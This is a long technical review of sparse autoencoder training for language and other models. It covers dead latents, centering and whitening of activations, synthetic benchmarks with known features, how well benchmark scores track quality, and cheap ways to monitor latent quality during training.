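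The choice of center can affect how many latents start dead. Simon and colleagues use the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the activations, because a few extreme tokens can distort the ordinary mean. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents start dead without centering. Centering on the ordinary mean raises this to 92%, while centering on the geometric median lowers it to zero.

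Centering also improves what the SAE learns. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its best match in the decoder was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without. The average would be about 0.35 for 100 random latents in 50 dimensions, so an SAE of that size learns almost nothing about the true directions without centering.

The ESM3 evaluation used 187 protein annotations from the Swiss-Prot database. An annotation counted as captured if any single latent predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases found.

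| Latents | Captured without centering | Captured with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered SAE with 2,048 latents therefore captures more than an uncentered one with 8,192. The uncentered one probably had about as many live latents, roughly 2,050, since around 75% were dead on this layer in the main comparison. If so, the centered SAE's live latents are also better, perhaps because none of them have to reconstruct the mean. This comparison is rough because the table comes from SAEs with $k = 16$ and the 75% may come from a different $k$.

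The monosemanticity score uses a separate network to measure how similar the inputs that most activate a latent are. By this measure, centering gave the SAE on ESM3 more clear latents in total, but a typical live latent was less clear. The number of latents scoring above 0.5 about doubled, while the number with any score above zero rose from about 1,500 to 5,000, so the share of these that scored above 0.5 must have fallen by about 40%. Simon and colleagues, however, conclude that the surviving latents are more monosemantic.

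Having fewer dead latents doesn't guarantee better ones. Simon and colleagues also tried normalising each token's activations and rescaling them before training. This cut dead latents in the ESM3 SAE to about 20%, but that SAE captured fewer protein annotations than the one with 75% dead latents.

### When activations vary in too few directions

Centering still leaves most latents dead on Evo1, a genomic model. It lowers the share of dead latents at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% are still dead at the end. Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies along four directions. Latents aligned with those four have large values that vary a lot, so the others almost never rank in the top $k$. For example, if two latents have the values $5s$ and $2s$ for the same underlying signal $s$, the first always ranks higher when $s$ is positive.

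Simon and colleagues measure this concentration with the effective rank:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j \ln p_j\Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of the variance along the $j$-th principal component (one of the perpendicular directions that together account for all the variance). If ten components share the variance equally, the effective rank is 10. They recommend a stronger fix than centering when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold is a warning sign but not a strict rule, because in their results the image model DINOv2-L has an effective rank of 1.3% of the number of dimensions in its worst layer, yet only 2.3% of its latents start dead after centering.

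The stronger fix is PCA whitening, which rescales every principal component to the same variance. It eliminated dead latents at the start of training in every network tested. When the variances were equalised gradually on Evo1, the share of dead latents fell steadily and reached zero a little over halfway to full whitening. This is good evidence that uneven variances cause these deaths.

Whitening has a drawback, because it gives directions that barely vary as much weight in SAE training as those that vary most. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid part of this by reversing the whitening before they compute the reconstruction error. They tested this method on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. For TopK SAEs, whitening raised the sparse probing score with one latent from 0.754 to 0.809, but lowered explained variance from 0.837 to 0.794. The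 probing gain probably has little to do with dead latents, because Simon and colleagues found no low-rank problem in two other Pythia models.

Concentrated variance seems to matter for dead latents in the attention layers of language models. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B have more dead latents where the activations have a lower effective rank. The paper proposes Active Subspace Initialization, which starts all latents in the directions where the activations vary most. Combining this with the optimiser SparseAdam reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with a million latents. SparseAdam updates a latent's running averages only when the latent receives a gradient, so a single firing can't keep moving its weights for many steps afterwards.

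Wang and colleagues found that in their largest SAEs, AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new initialization alone, but reconstruction was worse. They conclude that the latents AuxK revived contributed little. This is more direct evidence about whether revived latents are useful than the earlier results, though it concerns reconstruction and not interpretability.

The new initialization doesn't help much in more extreme cases, where one or two directions hold nearly all the variance. It then works only if every latent starts in those directions, which defeats the purpose of having thousands of latents.

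### Stages in capacity

In the synthetic runs, the number of latents dead by TopK falls steeply during a short part of training, and the other dead latents then revive over a much longer period. Simon and colleagues explain both phases, so this is stronger evidence of staged learning than a bend in a benchmark curve.

The SAE's capacity, the number of latents it can use, changes in these stages. Simon and colleagues describe no matching jump in an interpretability score, and there probably isn't a large one. A latent that fires for the first time still has the random encoder direction it started with, so any clear meaning has to develop afterwards. A fast revival of poor latents could even lower the average autointerp score for a while.

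Most SAEs on language models probably go through a much weaker version of this process. Simon and colleagues were able to train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. They point out that Bricken and colleagues and Gao and colleagues centered their activations. The dead latents in those two studies therefore probably have other causes, such as a high learning rate or a strong sparsity penalty. In one ReLU SAE that Simon and colleagues had centered, a strong penalty raised the share of dead latents from zero to about 80% during training.

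Without centering, many latents start dead in some layers of language models, up to 33% in GPT-2 and 68% in ModernBERT, a model that encodes text instead of generating it. An uncentered SAE on such a layer could spend its early training reviving latents, but the synthetic runs can't show how long this would take, because the speed depends on the learning rate and the absolute size of the mean.

The analysis also mostly concerns TopK SAEs. Centering helps ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs too, but they can avoid dead latents by giving up sparsity. On Evo1 and AlphaFold3, centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but more than 640 latents fired on each input instead of the intended 64. Counts of live latents during training are therefore hard to interpret without L0.

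## Synthetic data in which the true features are known

When researchers generate the activations themselves, they know which features are present and can measure how well an SAE recovers them. Even on data built to suit SAEs, the best designs recover the features imperfectly, and two common benchmark scores often rank SAEs wrongly. The theory of recovery suggests that a latent can come to match its feature within a few training steps. If different latents do this at different times, the SAE as a whole could still improve smoothly.

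### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

The synthetic experiments on outliers and on features in a plane used about a hundred features each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a much larger test. Each synthetic activation is a weighted sum of known directions plus a constant:

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i\, d_i + b$$

The $d_i$ are nearly perpendicular random directions in 768 dimensions, and $c_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero when the feature doesn't fire. The cosine similarity between a feature's direction and the one most similar to it averages 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would be about this crowded in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

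The firing pattern imitates language. Frequencies follow Zipf's law, with a few very common features and many rare ones, and range from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, where a child can fire only if its parent does and siblings never fire together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. Weak random correlations also make some features tend to fire together. About 34 features fire on each sample.

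The standard test trains an SAE with 4,096 latents on 200 million samples. The synthetic data has four times as many features as the SAE has latents, because a language model probably also has more features than any SAE has latents.

Two scores compare the SAE's latents with the true features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different true feature by Hungarian matching and averages the absolute cosine similarities of their directions. F1 treats each latent as a detector for the true feature it most resembles and measures how accurately it fires. Both averages include dead latents, so they avoid the selection effect that distorts average autointerp scores. As with the similarity between two SAEs, the level expected by chance is above zero, since even a random latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its best match here.

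### What finished autoencoders recover

Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88. Classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. The activations therefore contain information that the SAEs don't fully separate.

Matching Pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time based on what the previous ones left unexplained, reconstructed the data best but scored poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso represented the features in fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell. Better reconstruction can therefore accompany worse latents, at least when comparing designs and datasets.

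A shortage of examples can't explain the imperfect recovery, because even the rarest feature fires about 100,000 times in 200 million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute it to the SAE designs and how they train, because the data fits the assumptions behind SAEs exactly. They also point out that an SAE with too few latents can lower its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. If the loss is lowest for such mixtures, longer training would refine the mixtures instead of separating the features.

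These scores are for finished SAEs, so they don't show the order in which the features were learned. Saving checkpoints would be an easy extension, because training one SAE takes only 15 to 20 minutes on an H100.

### Dead latents that still fire

At an L0 of 15, many latents in the Matryoshka SAEs and some in the BatchTopK SAEs counted as dead despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that these latents still fired, but far too rarely to count as alive. They suspect that training settled into a poor local minimum, a solution that small changes can't improve even though better ones exist.

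A latent that fires this seldom is very unlikely to represent a rare feature here, though it might in a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso counted dead latents over a million samples, in which even the rarest true feature fires about 500 times. A latent that never fires in those samples misses every occurrence of every feature, so it can't be a good detector for any of them.

The standard auxiliary loss, AuxK, trains every dead latent on the error of the whole SAE. But in a Matryoshka SAE, the first 128 latents also have to reconstruct the input by themselves, and their error is much larger. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gave the dead latents in each nested part their own error to reconstruct. This left fewer dead latents and gave better SAEs, especially at low L0. The improvement suggests that at least some revived latents learned real features, although the extra loss may also have improved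 the SAE in other ways.

### Testing benchmark scores against the truth

Chanin used the same data to check whether benchmark scores rise with true quality across 35 finished SAEs (five designs at seven levels of L0). Each benchmark had to be adapted to the synthetic data. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether some combination of two or three features is present, since a human concept may correspond to more than one feature. TPP used groups of four sibling features from the trees, and SCR used pairs of features from different trees.

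The table gives each score's rank correlation with MCC and F1. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the metric rank the SAEs in the same order, and −1 means that they rank them in reverse order.

| Score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, $k = 1$ | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, $k = 16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations, $k = 16$ | +0.87 | +0.51 |
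| TPP, $N = 10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N = 100$ | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing does best, but it can reach its ceiling early. With $k = 16$, almost every SAE detected single features with accuracy above 0.99, while their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A probing curve that levels off during training therefore doesn't show that the latents have stopped moving towards the true features.

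TPP with 500 latents removed correlates positively with MCC and negatively with F1, probably because of L0. As L0 rises and more latents fire, MCC holds steady or rises slightly, while F1 falls in four of the five designs. A score that depended mostly on the number of firing latents would show this pattern even if it did not measure how well the latents separate concepts.

SCR fails differently. At $N = 10$, a perfect SAE, built from the first 4,096 true directions and their exact strengths, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tend to get lower scores.

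These results help interpret the fall in SCR during Chanin's long training runs on Gemma-2-2B. At $N = 500$, SCR could fall even while an SAE improves. At $N = 10$, SCR follows true quality fairly well across the 35 SAEs, so its fall in the two BatchTopK runs is harder to dismiss. But this test included no checkpoints, and a score that ranks different designs correctly may still be misleading about changes within a single run.

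Chanin also argues that SCR at $N = 10$ is fragile, because its correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data. Each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs. With five SAEs, the rank correlation between two unrelated scores has a standard deviation of 0.5, so this part of the evidence is weak.

The test did not include autointerp, the score researchers most often use to judge whether latents are interpretable, because synthetic features have no text to describe. Autointerp therefore has no comparable check against known features.

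### How a latent can lock on to a feature

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen et al., 2025) proves that a form of SAE training can recover every true feature. Its data model resembles the benchmark's. Each activation is a sum $x = \sum_i h_i v_i$ of a few feature directions $v_i$ with nonnegative strengths $h_i$.

Their method, bias adaptation, controls how often each latent fires by adjusting its offset. The full version puts latents into groups with different target frequencies, each half of the one before, so that some latents suit common features and others rare ones. Every 50 training steps, it does the following:

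1. Count how often each latent has fired since the last adjustment, and record its highest value.
2. If a latent fired more often than its target, lower its offset by a small fraction of that highest value.
3. If it fired on fewer than one input in a million, raise its offset by a small fraction of the average highest value in its group.

The last rule is meant to revive dead latents. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and learned latents that were more consistent across random starts.

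The proof covers a simpler version in which the encoder and decoder share one direction per latent, the offset stays fixed, the true directions are random, and each latent contributes so little to the output that latents don't influence each other. Under further conditions, every feature almost certainly gets its own latent, and the cosine similarity between the two approaches 1 as the problem grows. The number of steps needed does not grow with the number of features.

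The outline of the proof shows why this can happen fast. Let $\alpha_t$ be the cosine similarity between a latent and its feature after $t$ steps. Leaving out noise and small corrections,

$$\frac{1}{\alpha_t} \le 1 + \frac{q}{\alpha_{t-1}}, \qquad q \propto \frac{p}{d f}$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs on which the latent fires, $f$ is the share that contain the feature, and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Suppose $q$ is 0.1 and the latent starts with a similarity of 0.05. Then $1/\alpha$ falls from 20 to at most 3, 1.3 and 1.13, so the similarity rises to at least 0.33, 0.77 and 0.88. Most of the change takes two steps. Each step here uses the whole dataset, so the count can't be converted into tokens for ordinary training in small batches.

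A rarer feature has a larger $q$, which slows the rise. The latent then gets more of its updates from inputs that don't contain the feature. This suggests that common features are learned first, but the theorem can't establish that because it assumes all features are about equally common.

Two other conditions also rule out realistic data or SAEs. Any two features may share only a small part of their occurrences, well below $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ features. With 16,384 features, that limit is under 1%, whereas a child in the benchmark's trees fires together with its parent every time. The SAE must also be extremely wide:

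$$M \gtrsim n \, e^{\,b^2/(2h^2)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of latents, $b$ is the offset and $h$ is the typical strength of a feature when present. If each input contains three equally strong features and latents fire on 1% of inputs, $h^2$ is 1/3 and $b$ is about −2.3, which gives roughly 3,400 latents per feature. Chen and colleagues needed at most three latents per feature in the simulations that test this condition.

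They explain the gap by the interaction between latents, which the proof leaves out. Once a latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction error no longer contains it, so other latents can learn something else. The same interaction could make features appear one after another, with weaker ones learned once the strong ones are gone from the error. The theorem therefore supports the claim that single features are learned fast, but it gives little information about the order in which they are learned.

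Chen and colleagues believe theirs is the first SAE training algorithm with a proof of recovery. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (2021) had earlier proved a related result for an autoencoder whose latents fire in groups, showing that gradient descent moves the autoencoder's weights closer to the true ones.

In simulations, Chen and colleagues made half of 384 features rarer than the rest. When all latents had the same target frequency, recovery dropped significantly once the rarer features were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. With several target frequencies, the SAE still recovered a fair share of the rarer features when they were less than 0.1 times as common. Rare features were therefore harder to recover in these simulations, but the results don't show whether they would also be recovered later in training.

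### Many small steps, one smooth curve

An invented example shows how sudden learning of individual features could produce smooth curves. Suppose that feature $i$ fires with probability $1/i$ on each token, and that the SAE learns each feature all at once after it has fired 10,000 times. After $T$ tokens, feature $i$ has fired about $T/i$ times, so the SAE has learned the first $T/10{,}000$ features. The last column below shows the share of all feature firings that come from features already learned.

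| Tokens | Features learned | Share of 16,384 latents in use | Share of firings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 500 | 3% | 66% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 6% | 73% |
| 50 million | 5,000 | 31% | 88% |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 61% | 95% |
| 164 million | 16,384 | 100% | 100% |

The SAE learns each feature in a single step, but the number of learned features rises linearly until every latent is in use, at about 164 million tokens. Coverage, the share of feature firings that come from learned features, rises quickly and then flattens, and reconstruction would roughly follow it. At 10 million tokens, the SAE covers 73% of firings with 6% of its latents. Two scores can therefore level off at very different times even when the same simple rule determines both.

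In this example, 3%, 15% and 31% of latents are in use at 5, 25 and 50 million tokens. These shares are close to the match rates of 2%, 17% and 29% that Ghosh and colleagues measured at the same points for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. The agreement is mostly luck, because the figure of 10,000 firings is arbitrary. Frequency is also unlikely to be the main cause, since Lim and colleagues found that it predicts stability poorly.

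The example leaves out the strength of each feature. *Broken Latents*, a forum post about very small SAEs, describes a test with five latents and 20 independent features, in which more common features were weaker. The SAE learned the five features with the largest product of frequency and squared strength, which is how much a missing feature adds to the average squared error. It ignored 11 features that were more common but weaker. If the same product also determines the order of learning, an SAE could learn a rare but strong feature before a common but weak one.

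The example also assumes that features don't interfere with each other, that a free latent is always available, and that every latent ends up representing exactly one feature. Real SAEs have dead latents and latents that mix several features, and the learning rate changes during training. Once no latent is free, the SAE can learn further features only by replacing features it has already learned or mixing the new ones with them.

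The result also depends on how quickly firing frequency falls from the most common features to the rarest. In SynthSAEBench the rarest feature fires once in 2,000 samples, so under the same rule an SAE with enough latents would learn every feature within 20 million samples, a tenth of the standard run. A study of rare features would need data with even rarer ones, which the benchmark's software allows.

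### When a latent should die

All of this assumes that there are at least as many features as latents. *Broken Latents* also tests an SAE with eight latents on data with only four features. The features are perpendicular, equally strong, and each fires independently on 20% of inputs. A perfect SAE would use four latents, and the other four would die.

In an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty, only two of the spare latents died. Of the others, one duplicated a feature and one learned a combination of two features. The penalty explains both. When two features of strength 1 fire together, separate latents have values that sum to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a value of only $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, so the combination lowers the penalty. A duplicate doesn't raise the penalty, because two identical latents can split a value of 1 between them and the total is still 1.

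When the encoder and decoder had to use the same directions, the SAE learned the four features perfectly and the other four latents died. Here, the SAE with half its latents dead is better than the one with a quarter dead, and reviving the dead latents could only add duplicates or mixtures of the four features.

*Broken Latents* describes such a surplus of latents as unlikely for large language models, which probably have far more features than any SAE has latents. It describes a surplus as possible for smaller networks, such as those that play board games. A high share of dead latents in a language model's SAE is therefore still more likely to mean wasted capacity than a complete set of features.

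## Ways to track latent quality while training is under way

While an SAE trains, researchers usually track its loss, L0 and number of dead latents, none of which measures how easy the latents are to interpret. Checks that take little compute, such as comparing each latent's direction with its earlier directions, can show that latents are still changing, but researchers have to score a sample of latents to find out whether the changes are improvements. Most runs end after a number of tokens chosen in advance, and nobody appears to have tested a stopping rule against interpretability.

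### What each measure costs and what it misses

| Measure | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss and L0 | none | whether single latents match single concepts |
| Dead count | one counter per latent | whether live latents mean anything |
| Firing-frequency histogram | one counter per latent and a long window of text | what the latents respond to |
| Alignment score | as much arithmetic as encoding one token | differences among well-aligned latents |
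| Similarity to an earlier checkpoint | one saved copy of the weights | whether a change is an improvement |
| Agreement with a second run | training a second SAE | clear latents that only one run finds |
| Autointerp on 200 latents | about 400 calls to a language model | dead and very rare latents, faulty decoder directions |

A flat loss curve is weak evidence that the latents are good. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data. Over the last 4,000 updates, the loss typically changed by less than 0.1%, and reconstruction was close to the best possible. But in every setting, the SAEs had found fewer than 4% of the true features on average. About ten times too many latents fired on each input, so checking L0 would have revealed the problem. This check isn't possible with a language model, because nobody knows how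 many features are really active on each input.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives an example from language models of a change in the latents that the loss did not reflect. When further training changes a language model, an SAE trained on the old version reconstructs the new activations badly. Fine-tuning the SAE on a changed Pythia model removed most of that error, but classifiers that used only the top few latents still did worse than before, while classifiers that used all the latents did not. The latents therefore still contained the information about the tested concepts, but it was probably spread over more of them.

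The number of latents counted as dead depends on how long a latent must go without firing to qualify, and this window can be very short. Gerasimov and colleagues count a latent as dead after 20 batches without firing, or about 164,000 tokens.

Firing-frequency histograms can show details such as a separate hump of rare latents, but they require a lot of text. After $N$ firings, the relative error of a frequency estimate is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. For a latent that fires once per million tokens, reducing the error to 10% takes about 100 million tokens. If those tokens come from training, the count also mixes the latent's current behaviour with its much earlier behaviour. One solution is to use short counting windows for frequent latents and long ones for rare latents.

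### The alignment score

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a measure that needs only the SAE's weights. The alignment score of a latent is the inner product of its encoder and decoder directions:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot d_i$$

One score measures how much adding a firing latent's decoder direction to the input raises that latent's value. If the score is 1, the value rises just enough to reconstruct the added direction. If it is 0, the latent doesn't respond to the direction it contributes to the reconstruction.

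Brzozowski and Chung motivate the value of 1 with an SAE that has one latent, no offsets and a single input $x$. Perfect reconstruction requires $x = (e \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ must be a multiple $\alpha d$ of the decoder direction. Substituting $\alpha d$ for $x$ gives $\alpha d = \alpha (e \cdot d)\,d$, so $e \cdot d = 1$.

They use the inner product of a latent's encoder and decoder directions instead of the cosine similarity. Doubling the encoder direction and halving the decoder direction changes neither the inner product nor the reconstruction. The choice of measure matters when features overlap. Suppose two features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.6. For the first latent to give the right value when the second feature is present, its encoder direction must be perpendicular to the second feature. This turns the encoder direction 37 degrees away from the latent's decoder direction,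 so their cosine similarity is only 0.8. When the encoder direction is scaled to give the right value, their inner product is still exactly 1.

In real SAEs, the scores of good latents can also differ somewhat from 1. For example, a latent with an offset of −0.2 must have a score of 1.2 to give a value of 1 for a feature of strength 1.

### Evidence that alignment reflects quality

Brzozowski and Chung plotted the scores of public SAEs for Pythia-70M, Llama 3 8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each histogram has two peaks, with many latents near 1 and a substantial share near 0. They call this pattern overlooked, but in 2023 Bricken and colleagues had reported the same split between useful latents and the ultralow density cluster.

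On ReLU SAEs for a small Pythia model, a latent's alignment score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely the latent matched one in a larger SAE, and 0.32 with its autointerp score. The second correlation means that alignment accounts for only about 10% of the variation in autointerp scores. A difference in average autointerp score between misaligned latents and the rest could produce all of that correlation. A gap of 0.13 would be enough if a fifth of latents were misaligned and scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.15. The alignment score is therefore better suited to counting probable artefacts than to ranking the other latents.

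The two peaks don't appear in every SAE. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) penalized the squared size of the SAE's weights and measured the cosine similarity between encoder and decoder directions. On Pythia-70M, the penalty gave TopK SAEs a distinct cluster of well-aligned latents, but in BatchTopK SAEs it lowered the similarities overall without separating the latents into two groups. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as alive if its similarity exceeds 0.1. This cutoff works well when few latents lie near it, but it would be arbitrary for those BatchTopK SAEs.

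All of these histograms describe finished SAEs, so they don't show when the two peaks form. The timing probably depends on how the SAE is initialized. Many SAEs, including those trained with SAEBench's default code, start with identical encoder and decoder directions of length 1. Every latent then has an alignment score of 1 before it has learned anything, and a latent that never fires may keep that score throughout training. With independent random directions, every score starts near 0 and has to rise. A latent reset by the method of Bricken and colleagues starts at about a fifth of the average encoder length. A high alignment score early in training is therefore meaningful only for latents that have fired often enough for their weights to change.

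### Fixing the score at one

Aligned training builds the constraint into the SAE. Training adjusts a free vector $v_i$ for each latent, and the code computes the encoder direction from it:

$$e_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\|d_i\|^2}\, d_i$$

Taking the inner product with $d_i$ gives $v_i \cdot d_i + 1 - v_i \cdot d_i$, which is 1 for any $v_i$. The method adds no new settings to tune.

Aligned training greatly reduces the number of dead latents. About 20% of latents were dead in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, compared with almost none after aligned training. The number also fell in TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, and in runs of both 50 million and 500 million tokens. One likely reason is that the encoder vector can no longer shrink to zero while the decoder vector keeps its length. A very negative offset or a large constant shift in the activations could still keep a latent from firing.

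Reconstruction improved at matched sparsity too. An older, stricter method, which ties the encoder and decoder directions together, also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse. This may be because overlapping features require the encoder direction to tilt away from the decoder direction, and tying prevents that.

Brzozowski and Chung also tracked how similar SAEs from different random starts were during training, using TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B. From early in training, the aligned SAEs were more similar to each other than ordinary ones were, and the gap widened over time.

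The evidence on interpretability is thinner. The reported SAEBench test of latent quality is spurious correlation removal (SCR), which Chanin recommends against using. On Pythia-160M, aligned SAEs scored higher than ordinary ones at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary SAEs scored slightly higher up to an L0 of about 110, and aligned SAEs scored higher above that. These results don't show that people would find the aligned latents easier to understand.

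The constraint gives every latent an alignment score of 1 whatever its quality, so the score no longer helps track quality. The cosine similarity could still be informative, because $v_i$ can add any amount perpendicular to $d_i$ and so turn the encoder direction far away from $d_i$. Nobody seems to have checked whether low cosine similarity still indicates poor latents after aligned training.

### Comparing a latent with its earlier self

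Comparing each latent's directions with its own directions in a saved checkpoint takes about as much arithmetic as encoding two tokens. Searching all latents for the best match takes more, but for an SAE with 65,536 latents it is still only about as much as encoding 65,536 tokens.

There is little published data of this kind. According to an informal forum comment about SAEs on GPT-2, about 70% of latents matched between 100 million and 400 million tokens, although the loss had barely changed. If that is typical, almost a third of latents can still change considerably after the loss has nearly levelled off. But the comment doesn't include a curve, the size of the SAE, or how similar two directions had to be to count as a match.

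Korznikov and colleagues made the best measurements within a single run, comparing decoder directions after 5% and 10% of training with their starting values. Those comparisons show how far latents had moved by then, but not when they stopped moving. The public snapshots from Chanin's runs would show how latents moved throughout training, without any new training.

Comparing only successive checkpoints can hide slow change. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with its previous checkpoint each time, and each change is in a new random direction. Its similarity with the first checkpoint falls to about $0.97^{10}$, or 0.74, after ten checkpoints and to 0.43 after 28. Comparing the latent with a fixed early checkpoint as well would reveal this drift.

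Some of the movement in a latent's direction is only jitter from a high learning rate. If the direction moves around a fixed point, its similarity to an earlier checkpoint should be about the same whether the checkpoints are 50 million or 500 million tokens apart, whereas if it is drifting, the similarity falls as the gap widens. Three or four checkpoints with different gaps between them are enough for a first look.

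Latents are usually matched by their decoder directions, which take little compute to compare. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared two small SAEs on GPT-2 and found that, when decoder similarity was above 0.5, it explained 87% of the variation in how similarly two latents fired. During training, though, one should also track the encoder. In the frozen-decoder SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, the decoder directions never moved, so comparing decoders alone would have shown no change while the encoder learned when latents should fire.

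### A second run, or a substitute for one

Training a second SAE in parallel from a different random start shows which latents reappear, a sign of quality that one run can't provide directly. This doubles the compute needed for SAE training, but both SAEs can share the language model's activations. Comparing them needn't take much compute, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that greedy matching identified almost the same matched latents as the slower Hungarian method (about 98% overlap).

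Someone who trains many SAEs on the same layer could instead do the extra runs once and use them to train a classifier like that of Gerasimov and colleagues. Their classifier uses decoder directions to identify latents that no other run finds, with an F1 score of about 0.73. Applying such a classifier to every checkpoint of a new SAE would take almost no compute. However, its accuracy would need to be checked at each stage of training, because the classifier that Lim and colleagues fitted at 50 million tokens became much less accurate by a billion tokens.

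### How many latents to score

None of these measures replaces reading what latents fire on, and autointerp is the usual way to automate that. Scoring 1,000 latents at every checkpoint is expensive, so a smaller sample is tempting. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the average of 200 latents has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{200}} \approx 0.011$$

The assumption of 0.15 is reasonable. Chanin's reseed noise of 0.004 with 1,000 latents implies about 0.13. For two independent samples of 200, the standard error of the difference is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, and the averages must differ by about

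$$1.96 \times 0.15 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{200}} \approx 0.03$$

before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A true change of exactly 0.03 would pass this test only half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the change would have to be about 0.042. In comparison, the average gain on Gemma-2-2B between budgets of 5 and 50 million tokens was only 0.019.

Following the same latents gives a more sensitive comparison, because stable differences between latents cancel out. How much this helps depends on the number of passages in the test. With the 14 passages that SAEBench uses and a true accuracy of 0.8, chance alone gives a latent's score a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 / 14$, or 0.0114, which is about half of the total variance of 0.0225. The other half comes from real differences between latents, and following the same latents removes it. The table shows the smallest difference that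 200 latents can reliably detect, assuming that they all improve by about the same amount.

| Comparison | 14 test passages | 100 test passages |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent samples | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| The same latents twice | 0.021 | 0.008 |

Pairing works much better with longer tests, because pairing removes the differences between latents and longer tests leave little other noise. The thresholds rise if some latents improve while others get worse. If the changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 across latents, the smallest threshold becomes 0.010.

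At each checkpoint, one can also use the same sample to score both a new description from the language model and the one it wrote at the previous checkpoint. If a latent switches from medical words to fragments of code, the ordinary score, which uses the new description, may stay flat, but the old description's score would drop sharply.

### When latents die, revive or start again

Pairing latents by index assumes that latent 512, for example, is the same latent at both checkpoints. If the training code reset it in between, the index now refers to a different latent, and comparing the two scores is meaningless. The AuxK loss can have a similar effect more gradually, by changing what a dead latent represents before it fires again.

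Deaths and revivals also change which latents an average covers. Comparing only the latents alive at both checkpoints avoids this, but it leaves out those the SAE lost or gained in between.

One workable solution is to sort the latents into groups, as *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) does for SAEs trained separately on successive checkpoints of a language model. It calls a latent stable if it has a match at the next checkpoint, died if it was alive and has no match, and born if it is newly alive and has no match. Tracking these groups is easier within one SAE run, because latents keep their indices and the training code can record every reset. A report could then give the paired change in score for latents that stayed alive, the number of latents that died and their last scores, and the number that were born or revived and their first scores.

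The list of latents to follow should be chosen before training starts, from all the latents, alive or dead. A list chosen from the live latents at a later checkpoint leaves out those that died earlier. Comparing the list with a small fresh sample at each checkpoint helps show whether it still represents the SAE.

### Scores by frequency, and over all latents

Averaging latent quality separately within bands of firing frequency would show whether the latents themselves have changed or only the mix of frequent and rare ones. It would also show whether frequent latents mature before rare ones, provided each latent stays in one band throughout, such as its band at the end of training.

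Splitting latents into bands requires a larger total sample to detect the same difference within each band. With 50 latents in each of four bands, two independent samples must differ by about 0.06 to be distinguishable. Using about 200 latents per band would bring the threshold back to 0.03, but would require scoring four times as many latents. For the rarest band, finding enough passages may take more work than the scoring.

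Averages over live latents should also be reported with a figure for the whole SAE. Jedryszek and Crook trained an ordinary TopK SAE with 16,384 live latents, and all 300 sampled received a valid description. With the weight penalty, only 1,699 latents were alive, and 185 of 300 sampled received one. Among latents with valid descriptions, autointerp scores were about the same in both SAEs, but the number of such latents was roughly 16,000 without the penalty and about 1,050 with it.

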